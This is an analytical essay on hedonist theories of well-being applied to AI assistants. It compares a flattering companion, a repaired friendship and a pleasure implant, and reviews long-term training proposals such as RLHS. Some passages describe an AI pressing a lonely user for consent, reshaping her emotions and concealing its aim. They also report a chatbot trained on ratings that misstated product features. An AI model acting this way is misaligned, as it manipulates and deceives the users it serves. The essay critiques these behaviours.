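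The truth-adjusted version deals better with flattery. If pleasure in something false counts for a tenth, and all her pleasure in the companion rests on the false belief that it admires her, the companion is worth 15 points in a year instead of 150. The friendship then catches up on day 75. But the adjustment doesn't lower the value of the implant, because the implant does work.

| Totals after one year | A: companion | B: friendship | C: implant |
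| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative hedonism | 150 | 305 | 2,920 |
| Mill, if friendship counts 5 times | 150 | 1,685 | 2,920 |
| Mill, if friendship counts 10 times | 150 | 3,410 | 2,920 |
| Attitudinal, if the implant gives only a mood | 150 | 305 | 0 |
| Attitudinal, if she is pleased that it works | 150 | 305 | 2,920 |
| Truth-adjusted, if she is pleased that it works | 15 | 305 | 2,920 |

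Adjusting for desert could reverse the result, but only if pleasure in the implant counted for less than about a tenth of its strength. The developers would have to choose that weight, and they couldn't justify it by pointing to how pleasant the implant is.

### The hedonist's defences

Hedonists have several reasons for thinking that a sensible AI would leave the writer's brain alone. The most obvious is that real implants have side effects, such as mania. In this example, though, the side effects would have to be enormous to outweigh the pleasure. Five years at +8 total 14,600 points, while forty years that include the first 20 days of mending the friendship total 14,540, so quantitative hedonism would narrowly favour the implant even if it killed her after five years. The objection would also no longer apply if an engineer removed the side effects.

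The AI might also be wrong about what will please her, which is a strong objection to an untested device. If the implant either works or does nothing, it needs only about a 10 per cent chance of working to offer more expected pleasure over a year than the friendship. But if failure would leave her at −8 a day, it needs about a 55 per cent chance. A hedonist can therefore insist on careful trials, and can also doubt their results, because an implant might change what people say about their moods without improving the moods as much. But once researchers had good evidence that the pleasure was real, the hedonist could no longer object on these grounds.

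If people often misjudge what will please them, the writer's distaste for the implant is poor evidence that she would be worse off with it. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, gives procrastination, overeating and drinking as examples of how badly people pursue their own happiness, and suggests that AI could help.

Another defence is that people do better when they choose for themselves, because they usually know their own tastes and many enjoy making decisions. A hedonist can value choice for both reasons, but only as a means to pleasure. If the AI predicts the writer's pleasure better than she can, her choice adds no useful information. She may enjoy deciding, but even if that added 2 points a day, it would raise the friendship's total for the year only to 1,035.

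*Happiness* describes a stronger way to protect choice, which is to abandon hedonism and put autonomy on a list of things that are good for people in themselves. It would then rarely be right to conclude that imposing an experience on someone had made her life better, however pleasant the experience. But the textbook notes that if autonomy and happiness determine which experiences benefit a person, it is unclear how much the other goods on the list add.

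A hedonist about well-being can instead add a moral rule that nobody may fit an implant without the person's consent. An AI that followed this rule could not force the surgery on her, but it could still offer her the implant every evening and save its best arguments for the nights when she was loneliest. By its estimate, she would lose 2,615 points in the first year alone by refusing, so it has a strong reason to persuade her.

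The AI could also change what the writer would consent to. Ifländer and colleagues compare the gradual reshaping of a person's emotions to the way people come to endorse the limits they live under. They argue that emotions influence what a person notices, so someone whose feelings have changed may not notice what she has stopped caring about. After some weeks with a flattering companion, the writer might sincerely say that friends are too much trouble and agree to the implant. A better rule would require her to have consented to the implant before the AI influenced her. A hedonist can adopt this rule, but can't defend it by saying that the earlier refusal was better for the writer, because the later agreement leads to more pleasure.

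### Aiming at someone else's pleasure

The paradox of hedonism is that people who aim at their own pleasure often get less of it. Sidgwick, who called it the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism", thought it makes the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" rather than futile, since a sensible hedonist has to put her goal out of sight to some extent. He saw no great difficulty in doing this once people understood the danger.

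There are at least two reasons for the paradox. First, paying attention to your own pleasure can reduce it. A guest who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a dinner party stops listening to the conversation she would have enjoyed. Second, many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. Sidgwick discusses the moralist Joseph Butler, who distinguished self-love, the impulse towards one's own pleasure, from impulses towards particular things such as honour, power or another person's good. A novelist who cared nothing for her characters and wanted only the pleasure of writing would probably get little of it.

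Neither reason prevents someone else from pursuing a person's pleasure. A host can focus on her guests' enjoyment while they think about the food and the gossip. An AI could likewise keep track of the writer's pleasure and leave her absorbed in her work and her friends. It might also protect her from her own impulses. Sidgwick observes that a man who has fasted too long may eat food he knows is bad for him, because hunger is a desire for food, not for happiness. Someone looking after his pleasure could stop him from eating it.

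The paradox can return if the writer learns what the AI is doing, because a compliment usually pleases her less when she knows the speaker only wants to cheer her up. But this gives an AI that cares only about her pleasure a reason to conceal its aim rather than give it up. The hedonist can object to the concealment only if it leads to pain, such as the shock of discovering it.

The paradox of hedonism disappears with the implant, because the pleasure doesn't depend on the writer's attention or on her wanting anything else. She can ask herself every hour whether she is happy and still feel wonderful. The paradox is a better argument about present systems, which must rely on proxies for pleasure. An AI that tries to help her keep her friends may give her more pleasure than one that tries to make her smile, because it is easy to make someone smile without giving her much pleasure. That argument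 weakens as measurements of pleasure improve.

### For and against accepting the implant

The case for the implant starts from the writer's unhappiness. Most people approve of relieving misery with pills, and doctors already use electrodes against chronic pain. If it is good for a device to raise someone from −8 to 0, a hedonist can ask why going from 0 to +8 should be different. People's revulsion may come largely from the craving, boredom and neglect they associate with electrodes, which the example excludes. *Happiness* cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. If only the feel of those moments matters, it seems perverse to turn down a device that would improve nearly all the moments she has left.

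Critics object that with the implant on, the writer's well-being would be the same whether her friend forgave her, betrayed her or died, and whether she wrote another story or stared at a wall. Hedonists can reply that she wouldn't mind, but critics think her not minding is part of what would be wrong. If hedonism is true, the device would also be the best present for almost anyone, whatever their tastes and talents. The case for implanting it would be stronger for a healthy baby than for the writer, because the baby has more years to gain. Many people who would allow it for a woman in hopeless misery would be horrified to see a surgeon fit one to a newborn.

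A hedonist can attribute some of that horror to moral worries about consent, or to practical worries about who would look after a world full of contented people. An AI might deal with the practical worries. But the horror probably wouldn't vanish if machines did all the work, and then the hedonist would have to say that people were mistaken about what is good for the baby.

The writer's case is a poor test of who is right, because even someone who thinks that real friendship and contact with reality are good in themselves can accept the implant for her if her life without it would be bad enough. A better test is a woman who already has friends and absorbing work and whose days average +6. The implant would add 730 points a year. A quantitative hedonist has to say that she would be better off with it, while someone who puts enough weight on the friends and the work can say that she would be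 worse off. Which of them is right depends on whether anything besides how a life feels makes it go well, and improving the device would not settle that.

### Training assistants for the long term

Nobody is training chatbots to recommend such implants. Developers and researchers worry about option A, and several have proposed making assistants serve people's long-term well-being.

The easiest proposal to test is in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, a customer wants some feature, such as very high resolution in a television, and has to ask the chatbot which of three products has it. Training usually rewards the chatbot for the rating it receives at the end of the conversation. Liang and colleagues instead simulated what happened after the purchase and showed the judge the result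 before asking for a rating. The simulation did not rely on the chatbot's claims about the products, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating.

They also scored how well the customer had actually done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. With ordinary training, satisfaction ratings rose while this score fell below zero, and the chatbot claimed that televisions had a resolution they lacked. With the delayed ratings, both satisfaction and the score rose. Another language model played the customer and judge in training, but Liang and colleagues also found gains in a study with human users.

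The score measures whether customers got what they wanted at a good price, so it is not hedonist, but the method would also work with pleasure as the score. If asked about the companion after a year, the writer might well mark it down, because hindsight corrects false expectations. She would still give the implant top marks, because it does what it promised.

Much depends on what developers mean by the long term. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes training chatbots on heart symbols that users attach to answers, partly because the hearts are associated with "long-term satisfaction", such as whether users keep returning and engaging. The writer would return to her companion for fifty days, so the companion could look like a success by this measure. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares more about whether people accomplish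 what they came for than about time spent, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. OpenAI also looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to something useful. That is often true, but people also return to things that hold their attention without helping them. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says the company expects a council of experts to help it "define and measure well-being".

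Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes rather than momentary feelings. They point out that a woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy. A hedonist could agree, since her joy may outweigh the pain and the years that follow also count. But Anderson and colleagues decline to commit to any one theory of well-being. For research studies, they suggest questionnaires about life satisfaction, positive emotion, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. To avoid paternalism, they would let users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and users could always overrule it.

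These measures would count against the companion if the writer came to regret it. They would be less reliable against the implant. Its user would have few accomplishments to report, but she would feel no regret, and she might rate her life and even her neglected friendships highly, because good moods tend to improve people's answers to such questions. Anyone who thinks her friendships matter in themselves would have to check on her friends too.

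In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose making human flourishing a technical goal of AI development. They treat hedonic theories as one of four families of views about the good life, along with theories based on desires, lists of objective goods and the development of human capacities. They want AI to draw on all four, and they object to treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise. They also distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, in line with her own higher goals, from goals that others set for her. A user whose considered goal was to feel as good as possible could presumably authorise the implant, so their safeguard depends on what she wants and how she came to want it.

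Some companies also write down how they want their AI systems to behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which asks them to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, and should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. The document treats flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty and encouraging real connection as signs of care. An assistant that followed it would help the writer mend her friendship. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals, so the document is evidence only of what the company intends.

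None of these is a hedonist standard, although Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations feeling better off. A hedonist could still support most of them because, as Sidgwick argued, people often get more pleasure by aiming at something other than pleasure. She would treat honesty and friendship as rules of thumb that have worked well so far, and she would have to drop them for anyone who could get more pleasure without them.

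*Happiness* describes a more modest use of pleasure scores, as a limit on what a system may do while it pursues some other goal. The system gives each action a value Q for how well it serves that goal, and a separate model predicts the well-being U that the action would cause. If U is below a threshold τ, the system subtracts a penalty γ:

Q′ = Q − γ if U < τ, and Q′ = Q otherwise.

This would help stop a chatbot from suggesting something dangerous. But if the model looked only one day ahead and τ were −1, the filter would penalise the honest help, which scores −2 on the first day, and let the flattery and the implant through. If it looked a year ahead, all three options would pass.
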